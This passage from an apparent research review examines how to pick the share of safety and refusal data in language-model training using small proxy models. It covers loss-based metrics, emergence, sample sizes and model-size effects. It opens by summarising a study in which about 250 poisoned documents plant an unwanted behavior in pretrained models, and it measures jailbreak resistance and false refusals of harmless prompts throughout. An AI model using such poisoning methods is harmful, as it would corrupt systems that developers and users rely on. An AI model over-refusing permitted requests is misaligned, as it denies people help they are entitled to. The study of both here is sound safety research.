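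*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, varied the amount of clean data mixed with malicious documents. The researchers pretrained models with 600M to 13B parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant an unwanted behavior at every size, although their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035 percent in the smallest model to 0.00016 percent in the largest. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models also made little difference. In fine-tuning too, the number of malicious examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

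An experiment with image generators seems to show the opposite. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2B model on image sets that differed in size and in how many unsafe images they contained, then measured how often the model produced unsafe images.

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94M | 0 | 0% | 16.6 |
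| 7.94M | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6 |
| 1M | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5 |
| 1M | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2 |
| 8.64M | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4 |

The same 96,000 unsafe images did more harm in a dataset of 1M images, where they made up 9.6 percent, than in one of 7.94M, where they made up 1.2 percent. With the share fixed at 1.2 percent, cutting the dataset from 7.94M to 1M images made no statistically significant difference. The rate of harm was clearly higher with a dataset of 100,000 images, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety. They conclude that harm depends on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their absolute number.

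The image study and the poisoning study conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Every image model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or 25.6M images in total, regardless of dataset size. The model therefore trained on each of the 96,000 unsafe images about 3 times with the large dataset and about 26 times with the small one. Counting repeats, that is about 310,000 unsafe images with the large dataset and about 2.5M with the small one. In runs of equal length, a higher share of data from one source always means more training on that source, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the amount. Souly and colleagues could separate them because their longer runs contained the same number of malicious documents as their shorter ones.

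But refusals differ from a planted behavior that ordinary text hardly ever contradicts. Harmful requests have a lot in common with harmless ones, so every ordinary question the model learns to answer also teaches it something about when not to refuse. The Manacá scan is the closest evidence, because each of its runs trained on the same 1,539 refusals for the same three passes. As the share of refusals fell from 76 to 42 percent, the number of harmful prompts refused fell from all 16 to 14, and false refusals fell from 11 to 2. Violations may therefore depend mostly on the number of refusals in the training data, and false refusals on the balance between refusing and answering.

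If that holds more widely, keeping the number at 1,000 would be a better starting point for the 100,000-example run than keeping the share at 10 percent. Those 1,000 examples would be 1 percent of the larger run, and some evidence suggests that can be enough. In the DataRx experiments, 1 percent Aegis data, or about 70 to 100 examples per run, cut Llama 3's violation rate by more than half. However, that model already had safety training, and a team starting from a pretrained model might need more. The Manacá scan did not test shares this low, since refusals made up at least a third of every mixture.

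A team doesn't have to choose between the two rules in advance. It can write the number of safety examples for the longer run as

n₂ = n₁ · (N₂/N₁)^a,

where n₁ is the best number in a run of N₁ examples, and n₂ is the number to use in a run of N₂. With a = 1 the team keeps the share, and with a = 0 it keeps the number. Searches at two lengths on the proxy give an estimate of a. For example, if the best number is 1,000 in a run of 10,000 examples and 2,000 in a run of 40,000, then a is 0.5. The formula then gives about 3,200 safety examples for a run of 100,000, a share of 3.2 percent.

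AutoScale uses the same kind of extrapolation for pretraining sources, but none of the studies above tested it on refusals. The team should fit harmful and borderline prompts separately, because their benefits may diminish at different rates. It should also make the same number of passes over the data in every run, or count an example each time the model trains on it. The estimate of *a* would still come from a single model size, and Bianchi and colleagues say they do not know whether the number of safety examples needed stays constant as models grow.

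## From loss on safety data to refusal rates

The experiments in the previous section counted refusals in models' responses. Loss is easier to measure on a small proxy because it doesn't require a judge and can be computed even for a model too weak to hold a conversation. A team might compute each proxy's loss on safe responses to harmful prompts and pick the mixture with the lowest loss, but that mixture can still produce a model with poor refusal behavior. Counting refusals on small models is also unreliable, because unusable answers can be counted as safe and a few hundred test prompts are too few to tell similar mixtures apart.

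### Why a lower loss need not mean better refusals

As in the DoReMi example, loss is an average over all the tokens in a response, but the first few often determine whether the response is a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96 percent of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the pretrained version, which had no safety training. It gave harmful responses 68.6 percent of the time when it wrote the whole response, but only 2.1 percent of the time when they started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". This suggests that the pretrained model could already continue a refusal, even though it seldom started one.

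Averaging can therefore put two mixtures in the wrong order. In this invented example, two models have each trained on a different mixture, and the test responses are refusals of 100 tokens:

| | Probability of starting the refusal | Loss on the first token | Average loss on the other 99 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.504 |
| Model B | 90% | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.516 |

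A search by loss would choose model A, although model B starts a refusal more than twice as often. Model A predicts the wording of the explanation slightly better, and in the loss this outweighs its much worse prediction of the token that starts the refusal.

Predictable wording can also lower the loss while making a model's judgment worse. Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each safe response from which they had removed the stock refusal. A fixed phrase is easy to predict, so it should reduce the average loss on these responses, though they did not measure this. After training on them, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 44 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 71 percent without the phrase. In another test, they added the stock refusal only to responses whose prompts contained the word "shoot". Linking the refusal to that word makes the training data easier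 to predict, but it also causes false refusals. The model answered 72 percent of harmless prompts containing the word, down from 88 percent.

How much a model's safety behavior depends on the opening of its response varies with the method of safety training. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions using KL divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token predictions differ. On harmful answers, the difference was largest at the first few tokens. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern for preference tuning with DPO, but a more even change across the response for SFT with augmented data. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, the difference stays high through the reasoning and the answer. In such models, the decision to refuse may come partway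 through the reasoning, and a loss on the opening words would not measure it.

A second problem is that loss is measured on text the model didn't write. The model predicts each token from the reference response up to that point, never from its own earlier words. Predicting "cannot" after "I apologize, but I" lowers the loss, even if the model's own response would have begun with "Sure". Loss also gives no credit for a good refusal in different words. This can be misleading after preference tuning. In the dual-objective experiments, the model trained with DPO gave the safe responses a lower probability than the original model had. DPO depends only on the gap between the safe and harmful responses, so both can become less likely. A team that looked only at the loss on safe responses would conclude that the safety training had failed.

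Finally, loss on refusals cannot detect false refusals, since a model that refuses everything may predict refusals very well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracks a more direct measure, the total probability that a model gives to a fixed list S of refusal phrases:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over the phrases y in S,

where x is the prompt. During safety training of Qwen2.5 1.5B, this probability rose for harmful and borderline prompts together. It even reached about 10 percent for ordinary prompts in the early and middle stages of training, although the model still answered them. A team needs at least two losses to notice this, one on refusals of harmful prompts and one on helpful answers to borderline prompts.

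### How refusals can seem to appear suddenly

A model's refusal rate does not change in proportion to its tendency to refuse, even when that tendency is measured well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size, but the test result can jump from 0 to 1 because the test only records whether the score exceeds a threshold.

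Refusals fit this description when a model always gives its most likely response. Suppose it can only refuse or comply, and that the log-odds of refusing, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by 1 each time the model doubles in size. The log-odds also vary between harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. These assumptions give:

| Model size | Probability of refusing a typical harmful prompt | Harmful prompts refused |
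|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12% | 0% |
| 1B | 27% | 2% |
| 2B | 50% | 50% |
| 4B | 73% | 98% |
| 8B | 88% | 100% |

The probability rises by 15 to 23 points at every step, but almost all of the change in the refusal rate happens between 1B and 4B. More safety data could have the same effect as a larger model. If a better mixture raised the probability on a proxy from 12 to 27 percent, the team would see almost no refusals with either mixture and might decide that the change made no difference.

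Researchers have argued for years about this effect, which they call emergent abilities because larger models suddenly show abilities that small ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that most of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the expected score is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3 to 59 percent.

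"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the same answers improved smoothly when the score gave partial credit. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

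Later work found cases that this explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters through pretraining. On MMLU, all three stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, showed the same turning point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that still jump under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and KL divergence.

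An experiment on data mixtures suggests that a model's performance also depends on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights in the final layers of Qwen2.5 models with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most 0.5B models scored near zero because they could not format an answer correctly. At 10 percent, the 0.5B models split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored about 25 percent or better. The 1.5B models all reached that level with only 10 percent MMLU, although they also trained for five passes over the data instead of two.

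The two groups at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, so the scoring did not create them. Near such a threshold, a team that trains one proxy per mixture could rank two mixtures by luck. Testing each proxy on more prompts would not help, because the results vary between training runs. The team would have to train several proxies on each mixture with different random seeds.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two explanations by rescoring the same models with a continuous measure and counting a jump as real only if that measure jumps too. For safety data, the log-odds of refusing would be a suitable measure. If they rise steadily while refusals appear suddenly, the scoring creates the threshold, and the proxies may still contain useful information about the mixtures. If the log-odds stay flat and then jump,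 proxies below the jump provide little useful information.

A model probably doesn't need to be large to refuse at all. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a 28M-parameter model explicitly refused 31 of 80 prompts that it should not have answered. A real size threshold is more plausible for the detailed policy distinctions discussed earlier.

### Safe answers and unusable ones

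A 1M model that writes only meaningless text looks safe because it cannot answer. Proxies that can hold a conversation have a milder form of the same problem. When one misunderstands a harmful request, its violation rate falls just as if it had refused, but a larger model trained on the same mixture might understand the request and fulfill it.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often this happens. They gave ten models harmful requests with a web page that would help fulfill them. An automated judge then sorted a sample of the answers classed as harmless into refusals, unusable answers and a few that were partly harmful. In English, unusable answers made up 23.8 percent of the sample for models with 3B to 14B parameters, 11.8 percent for models with 27B to 31B, and 5.5 percent for four closed models.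 The groups also differ in training, so size may not explain the whole difference.

A comparison within the smallest group avoids that problem. When Nawal and colleagues translated the requests into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the average share of harmful answers from the same 3B to 14B models fell from 64.3 to 52.7 percent. But refusals stayed near 25 percent of all answers, while unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2 to 22.0 percent. The models gave less harmful help largely because they understood fewer of the requests. In a separate test, they could state the goal of almost every English request, but of fewer than half in each of the four other languages.

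Incoherent answers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models between 1B and 8B on ordinary tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. One task, ARC, consists of science questions answered with a single letter. Models trained on it often answered the unsafe prompts with a single character too, and Llama Guard, the model that judged harmfulness, marked many of these replies unsafe. The Qwen 4B model with the best ARC accuracy had a measured harmfulness of 48.7 percent, up from 27.0 percent before fine-tuning.

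Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the models in two ways, using Llama Guard for harmfulness and a second judge for compliance, meaning whether the model did what the prompt asked. The two scores agreed less closely for the smallest model, Llama 1B, than for larger ones, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because small models' answers are incoherent. As Llama 1B trained on general instructions, its harmfulness fell from the first pass over the data to the fifth while its compliance mostly rose, so a team would draw opposite conclusions from the two scores. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was less harmful than before on one set of unsafe prompts and more harmful on another.

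Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing fine-tuning settings by performance on a task with checkable answers, and reporting the perplexity of a model's responses next to its safety scores. High perplexity, which they measure with a separate language model, is a warning that the responses may be incoherent. A team comparing mixtures could go further and count unusable answers as a separate outcome. These are invented results for two proxies on 100 harmful prompts:

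| | Harmful answers | Refusals and other safe answers | Unusable answers | Harmful share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Mixture B | 30 | 65 | 5 | 32% |

Mixture A has the lower violation rate overall, but mixture B has the lower rate among usable answers. The last column only partly corrects for unusable answers, since the prompts a weak model can handle may be the easier ones. A result like mixture A's is mainly a reason to use a larger proxy. Borderline prompts need the same check, because an unusable answer to a harmless question is not a false refusal either.

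### How many prompts a comparison needs

A team that has solved these problems still has to deal with noise. With n independent prompts and a true violation rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 prompts and a true rate of 10 percent, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 6 and 14 percent. The test sets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined each have 200 to 700 prompts.

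Now suppose that one mixture has a true violation rate of 10 percent and another 7 percent. With 200 prompts for each, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of 2.8 points, almost as large as the true difference. The worse mixture will look better about one time in seven. To detect the difference with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of finding it) at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about

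n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.10 · 0.90 + 0.07 · 0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

prompts per mixture. They have to be independent, so ten paraphrases of the same request do not count as ten prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. If the two models get different results on only 5 percent of prompts, about 430 are enough. The team needs a similar calculation for false refusals.

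The problem grows with the number of mixtures. If a team tests twelve mixtures that all have a true rate of 10 percent, using 200 separate prompts for each, the lowest measured rate will be about 6.5 percent on average. The mixture with that rate will look clearly better than the rest, even though its true rate is the same. Testing the best few mixtures again on new prompts would reveal this.

A continuous score such as the log-odds can reduce the noise as well, because it registers a change on almost every prompt.

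### rBridge and a better score for small models

Researchers who use small models to predict reasoning ability face much the same problem. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1B model's accuracy on mathematics problems was mostly noise and even drifted downward as training continued, while larger models improved steadily. They made progress by keeping the small models and changing the score. Their method, rBridge, measures how well a small model predicts a good solution rather than whether it can solve the problem itself.

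A frontier model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model's score is its loss on that text, with each token weighted by the frontier model's confidence in it:

score of a token = −log p(token) · w(token),

where p is the small model's probability and w is the frontier model's confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are meant to emphasize steps that matter for the solution over formatting and other arbitrary choices. Koh and colleagues criticize DoReMi and RegMix for relying on ordinary loss, which treats every token alike.

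In their first test, models with 3.7M to 98M parameters ranked 25 pretraining datasets for a 1.2B target. rBridge put 80.8 percent of the pairs in the right order, and it needed at least 100 times less computation than the best alternative score to rank them equally well. In the second test, they compared 1B and 13B models at many points in training and fitted a curve that predicts the larger model's accuracy from the smaller one's score. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in the larger model's accuracy that the curve explains, averaged over six benchmarks:

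| Score of the 1B model | R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.485 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning, unweighted | 0.867 |
| rBridge | 0.874 |

Replacing the reference text produced nearly all of the improvement, and the weights added little. The benchmarks' own answers are often short or oddly formatted, while written reasoning looks more like the text a model sees in pretraining. The high R² values call for some caution because both models in the second test trained on the same data and improved as they saw more of it. A score can therefore track the larger model's progress even if it is no use for comparing mixtures. The first test is closer to what a mixture search requires, but it covered only two fairly easy benchmarks.

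Carrying the idea over to refusals would take more than new reference texts. Reasoning has one direction of improvement, whereas a model should become more likely to refuse harmful prompts without becoming more likely to refuse borderline ones. A suitable score would compare the two possible responses directly:

m(x) = log P(refusal | x) − log P(answer | x).

The team would average m separately over harmful prompts, where it should be high, and borderline prompts, where it should be low. For a model that always gives its most likely response, the fraction of prompts with m above zero should be close to the refusal rate.

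The team could estimate the two probabilities by adding up the probabilities of typical openings, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* does for refusals. The team should leave out any phrase that extends another on the list, because adding both would count the same responses twice. A fixed list misses refusals that begin with an explanation, like those Kim and Kim prefer. A strong model could write several safe and several unsafe openings for each prompt, which would cover more of these refusals. If the model being tested reasons before it answers, the team would have to sample the reasoning and measure m at the point where the answer begins.

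rBridge's weights would probably be a poor choice here. After "I'm sorry, but I", a strong model is almost certain that the next word is "can't", so that word would get a high weight although it settles nothing. On a difficult borderline prompt, the same model may be unsure how to begin, and the most important token would then get a low weight. A refusal score should instead give the most weight to tokens that distinguish a refusal from an answer.

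Such a score is useful only if it predicts what larger models do, and checking this requires small and large models trained on the same mixtures. Koh and colleagues tested mathematics, science, commonsense and code, but not refusals. The test suggested earlier, with the public models from *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, could include this score. If the average m of the 0.5B models predicts the 7B models' violation and false refusal rates better than the 0.5B models' own rates do, then small models contain information about refusals that can't be found by counting their responses.

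## How the safety share a model needs changes with its size

A larger model may need a different share of safety data than a small one, even if a team can measure refusals well on the small model. In 2024, Meta's Llama Team fine-tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on a range of mixtures and found that the 8B models needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B models. Later studies that compare model sizes support parts of this result and contradict others.

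### The Llama 3 result

The Llama Team varied the proportion of safety data to helpfulness data in its SFT mixtures and plotted each model's violation rate against its false refusal rate. The 70B models needed less safety data than smaller models and balanced the two errors better. The team's explanation is that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones. Model size also affected the results of preference tuning, so the team gave models of different sizes different safety mixtures.

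For the team in the opening example, this means that a share chosen on a 1B model may be too high for a 70B model. Meta did not publish the shares behind the points in its plot, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 8B models needed slightly more safety data than the 70B models or several times as much. The test prompts, more than 4,000 for each language or capability, are also internal, and the Llama Team acknowledges that nobody outside Meta can reproduce the numbers.

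The result is also about reaching a given level of safety, not ranking mixtures. The Llama Team does not report whether the best mixture for its 8B models would have been good enough for its 70B models.

### A toy model with two errors

A toy model can show how much a difference like this might mislead a search. Let s be the safety share, written as a fraction, and let the violation rate V and the false refusal rate F be

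V = e^(−as) and F = bs.

With a higher a, violations fall faster as the safety share rises. With a higher b, the same safety data causes more false refusals. The values are invented, but they match the Llama Team's description in that the large model has a higher a than the small one (20 instead of 8) and a lower b (0.3 instead of 0.6). The table gives all rates in percent.

| Safety share | Small model: V | Small model: F | Small model: total | Large model: V | Large model: F | Large model: total |
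|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.0 | 3.0 | 70.0 | 36.8 | 1.5 | 38.3 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 6.0 | 50.9 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| 20% | 20.2 | 12.0 | 32.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 18.0 | 27.1 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

As in the invented example for RegMix, the shares rank in the same order on both models by each error alone, but not by total error. Total error is lowest at 30 percent on the small model and at 20 percent on the large one, and the rank correlation between the two models' totals is 0.7. A team that used 30 percent for the large model would have a regret of about 1.4 percentage points. Using a second large run to test 40 percent, the small model's second-best share, would not help, because the large model's best share ranks third on the small one.

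A team that tolerates a loss of two points would accept a loss of 1.4 points. The mistake matters more if the team has a limit on violations. To reduce violations to 5 percent, the small model needs a safety share of about 37 percent, while the large one needs only 15 percent. If the team uses 37 percent for the large model, violations almost disappear, but the model refuses 11 percent of harmless requests instead of 4.5 percent.

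The toy model also gives a formula for the best share. Adding safety data stops being worthwhile when the violations it prevents are equal to the false refusals it causes, which happens where a · e^(−as) = b. Solving for s gives

best s = ln(a/b) / a.

| Model | a | b | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 | 0.6 | 32% |
| Same, but with fewer false refusals | 8 | 0.3 | 41% |
| Same, but learns to refuse faster | 20 | 0.6 | 18% |
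| Large model, with both advantages | 20 | 0.3 | 21% |

The large model learns to refuse faster, which lowers the best share of safety data, but it is also better at recognizing harmless requests, which raises the best share because extra safety data does less damage. A larger model therefore does not necessarily need a smaller share, since the effect depends on which ability improves more with size.

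Real curves are less regular than these because adding more of a safety dataset can increase violations, as Zhang and colleagues found at a single model size.

### The same refusals in fifteen models

Training models of different sizes on identical data can show how a and b change in practice. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think Before Refusal* with 15 pretrained models from 2B to 70B parameters. They trained each model on 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests with refusals, a safety share of 10 percent. No developer had safety-tuned the models, so differences in earlier safety tuning, a common problem when comparing sizes, could not affect the results.

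The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. The violation rates are for XSTest's harmful prompts. The false refusal rates are for XSTest's harmless prompts and for OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that language models often refuse.

| Family | Sizes | Violations (%) | False refusals, XSTest (%) | False refusals, OR-Bench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B → 13B | 1 → 0 | 31 → 34 | 52 → 74 |
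| Llama 2 | 7B → 70B | 2 → 0 | 26 → 36 | 26 → 54 |
| Llama 3 | 8B → 70B | 2 → 1 | 21 → 28 | 57 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B → 70B | 1 → 0 | 22 → 33 | 47 → 71 |
| Falcon | 7B → 40B | 5 → 1 | 31 → 28 | 39 → 75 |
| Gemma 1 | 2B → 7B | 10 → 2 | 26 → 29 | 32 → 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B → 9B | 17 → 4 | 11 → 15 | 29 → 36 |

In every family, the larger model had a lower violation rate and refused more harmless prompts on OR-Bench-Hard. It also refused more harmless prompts on XSTest in every family except Falcon. Several of the XSTest differences are only a few points and could be noise, but the pattern across seven families is less likely to be noise.

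The larger models seem to have learned to refuse more from the same 200 examples. This supports the Llama Team's finding that larger models need less safety data, but not its finding that they balance the two errors better. In the toy model, a would be higher for them and b no lower, so the best share would be 18 percent or less. Llama 2 70B complied with none of XSTest's harmful prompts and refused 36 percent of the harmless ones, so a smaller safety share might well have suited it better, but Si and colleagues did not try one.

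### Borderline examples seem to help larger models more

The two results may differ because the Llama Team included borderline prompts in its data, while this experiment had none to balance the refusals. A larger model may be able to make finer distinctions, but it still needs examples of them in its training data.

Si and colleagues also trained the models on refusals that began with a rationale, a short explanation about the request. With rationales written by GPT-4, false refusals on XSTest fell from 22 to 8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33 to 14 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Si and colleagues write that larger models make fewer false refusals after this training because they reason better. Their XSTest results support this for Llama 2 and Gemma 1, but in the other five families the largest model still made more false refusals than the smallest. The larger model improved by more percentage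 points in six of the seven families, though in most cases it also started with more false refusals.

*FalseReject* (2025) tests borderline prompts more directly, by fine-tuning five pretrained models from 0.5B to 8B on 12,000 examples from Tulu 3, with or without 1,300 borderline prompts and careful answers to them. Without the added prompts, Qwen2.5 0.5B gave no useful answer to 30 percent of harmless test prompts, and Qwen2.5 7B to 34 percent. With them, the rates fell to 4.4 percent for the 0.5B model and 0.8 percent for the 7B model. Adding the borderline prompts improved the results for all five models, but the smallest still failed over five times as often as the 7B model. The test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, so the failure rates on other prompts would probably be higher.

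The value of b depends on both the model's size and how much borderline data the mixture contains, and a larger model may gain more from that data. A team searching with a small proxy could therefore miss a better mixture for the target model if it varies only the total amount of safety data and keeps the proportion of borderline prompts in it fixed.

### Whether the order of mixtures holds

A few experiments tested several mixtures at more than one model size, so their results can show whether the mixtures rank in the same order at each size. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used two chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, to generate 64 responses each to 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. For each model, they kept the roughly 2,400 prompts that sometimes, but not always, led to a harmful response. They paired each prompt with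 one of the model's own safe responses, then trained the model on either the half that had most often led to harmful responses or a random half. In two further mixtures, they added an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

The table gives results on WildJailbreak's test prompts, with the totals calculated from the two rates.

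| Training data | 3B: V (%) | 3B: F (%) | 3B: total | 8B: V (%) | 8B: F (%) | 8B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless prompts only | 11.8 | 17.6 | 29.4 | 12.8 | 32.4 | 45.2 |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 1.1 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| Random harmful prompts | 0.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 3.1 | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| Hardest harmful, plus disguised harmless | 3.4 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 5.1 | 49.0 | 54.1 |
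| Random harmful, plus disguised harmless | 6.8 | 52.4 | 59.2 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 37.9 |

The rank correlation between the mixtures' results at 3B and 8B is 0.9 for violations and 0.8 for the total. By the total, the 3B model does best with no safety data, while the 8B model does best with the random harmful prompts and the disguised harmless ones. A team that used the best mixture from 3B would lose 7.3 points at 8B, but it could avoid the loss by testing the top two mixtures from 3B on the 8B model.

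The difference comes from false refusals. Adding the disguised harmless prompts to the random harmful ones lowered the 8B model's false refusal rate to about what it was after training on harmless prompts alone. The 3B model's rate was still 35 points higher than after harmless-only training. This fits the Llama Team's account, since the smaller model seems less able to learn to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones from the same kind of data.

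But the disagreement disappears on a second pair of test sets, from a collection called WildGuardMix. There, the five mixtures rank in the same order for both models, and both do best with no safety data. The best mixture is also the same for both models on the WildJailbreak prompts if a violation counts ten times as much as a false refusal. Both then do best with the hardest harmful prompts plus the disguised harmless ones, though at 3B only by a tiny margin. Equal weights make little sense for a team that wants protection from jailbreaks, since the original 8B model's unweighted total was 33.9, better than after any of this training.

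*Safety Mid-Training* compares three sizes of Qwen3, each fine-tuned on SFT mixtures with 0, 50 or 100 percent safety examples. It repeats the comparison with five training methods. Two of them fine-tune the base model directly, on reasoning written either by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or by the model itself. The other three add a stage of training on safety material between pretraining and SFT. Each table cell gives the violation rates in percent for safety shares of 0, 50 and 100 percent, in that order.

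| Training method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Claude's reasoning | 37.3 / 17.2 / 8.0 | 29.1 / 22.8 / 26.8 | 20.4 / 10.5 / 7.0 |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 26.3 / 17.2 / 18.7 | 13.6 / 10.8 / 9.9 | 11.6 / 12.6 / 9.2 |
| Safety Pretraining data, then SFT | 37.1 / 12.4 / 9.2 | 17.3 / 7.7 / 4.8 | 15.9 / 5.0 / 4.0 |
| Alignment Pretraining data, then SFT | 28.0 / 12.3 / 9.5 | 14.5 / 7.3 / 6.0 | 18.0 / 4.6 / 4.5 |
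| Safety mid-training, then SFT | 11.2 / 8.9 / 7.4 | 7.6 / 5.5 / 4.5 | 5.1 / 3.4 / 3.1 |

When models have had earlier safety training, the safety shares rank the same at every size, and more safety data always means fewer violations. When the base model goes straight to SFT, the ranking changes with size. Among models trained on their own reasoning, the 1.7B model does best with a 50 percent safety share, but that share is the worst of the three for the 8B model, 3.4 points worse than the best share. The rank correlation between those two sizes is −0.5, though with only three mixtures, a single swap in the ranking changes it a lot. Some of the gaps are also small enough to be noise, and the training text differed between sizes because each model wrote its own reasoning.

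The table covers violations but not false refusals, so the stable order in its last three rows is only partly reassuring. The researchers measured false refusals at different shares of unsafe prompts in mid-training, but only for the 4B model. With a share of 100 percent, the model refused 88 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, while 25 percent gave the best overall balance. They then used about 25 percent for the 1.7B and 8B models without repeating the comparison.

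*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest gap in size, comparing 7B and 8B models with 70B and 72B ones. The researchers used DPO to train chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, pairing each model's own unsafe answers to jailbreaks with safe answers from other models. They then tested each model on topics and kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

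In one experiment, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the share of safety data by mixing in general preference data. At both sizes and in both families, adding any general data made the models less safe, so 100 percent safety data always gave the fewest violations. They recommend leaving the general data out, but they base this on attack success, and a team that also counted false refusals might decide otherwise.

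False refusal rates differed between the models when the researchers varied the amount of safety data. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts after training on close to 4,000 examples, while the other three models' rates stayed roughly stable. Llama 3.1 8B reached high rates only with far more data. With 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35 percent of the main test set and 70 percent of the harder one. A team that chose 4,000 examples by testing the 8B model would have missed the false refusals at 70B.

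The jump at 70B conflicts with the Llama Team's finding that larger models balance the errors better, but it agrees with Si and colleagues' results for plain refusals. Size alone does not explain the jump, because Qwen2.5 72B kept a stable refusal rate even with 100,000 examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained the large models at ten times the learning rate of the small ones, with batches eight times as large. These settings cannot be the whole cause either, because both large models had them and only one began to refuse too much. But since Llama 8B and 70B were trained with different settings, the difference between them cannot be attributed to size.

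The best wording for safety data seems to carry over between model sizes better than the best amount does. In Si and colleagues' experiment, all 15 models made the fewest false refusals on XSTest when trained on refusals with rationales written by GPT-4, rather than on plain refusals or refusals with the model's own rationales. The same was true of 13 of the 15 on OR-Bench-Hard. When XSTest's violation rate is added to its false refusal rate, GPT-4's rationales still do best for every model except Gemma 2 2B, where they are one point worse. This is good evidence that a small model can help a team choose how to write its refusals, at least when the differences are large.

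### Why finished chat models say little about size

Testing chat models that developers have already released takes less compute. *FalseReject* tested 29 of them and found no consistent relationship between size and false refusals within the Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 families. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78 percent of the paper's borderline prompts, compared with 56 percent for Llama 3.1 405B.

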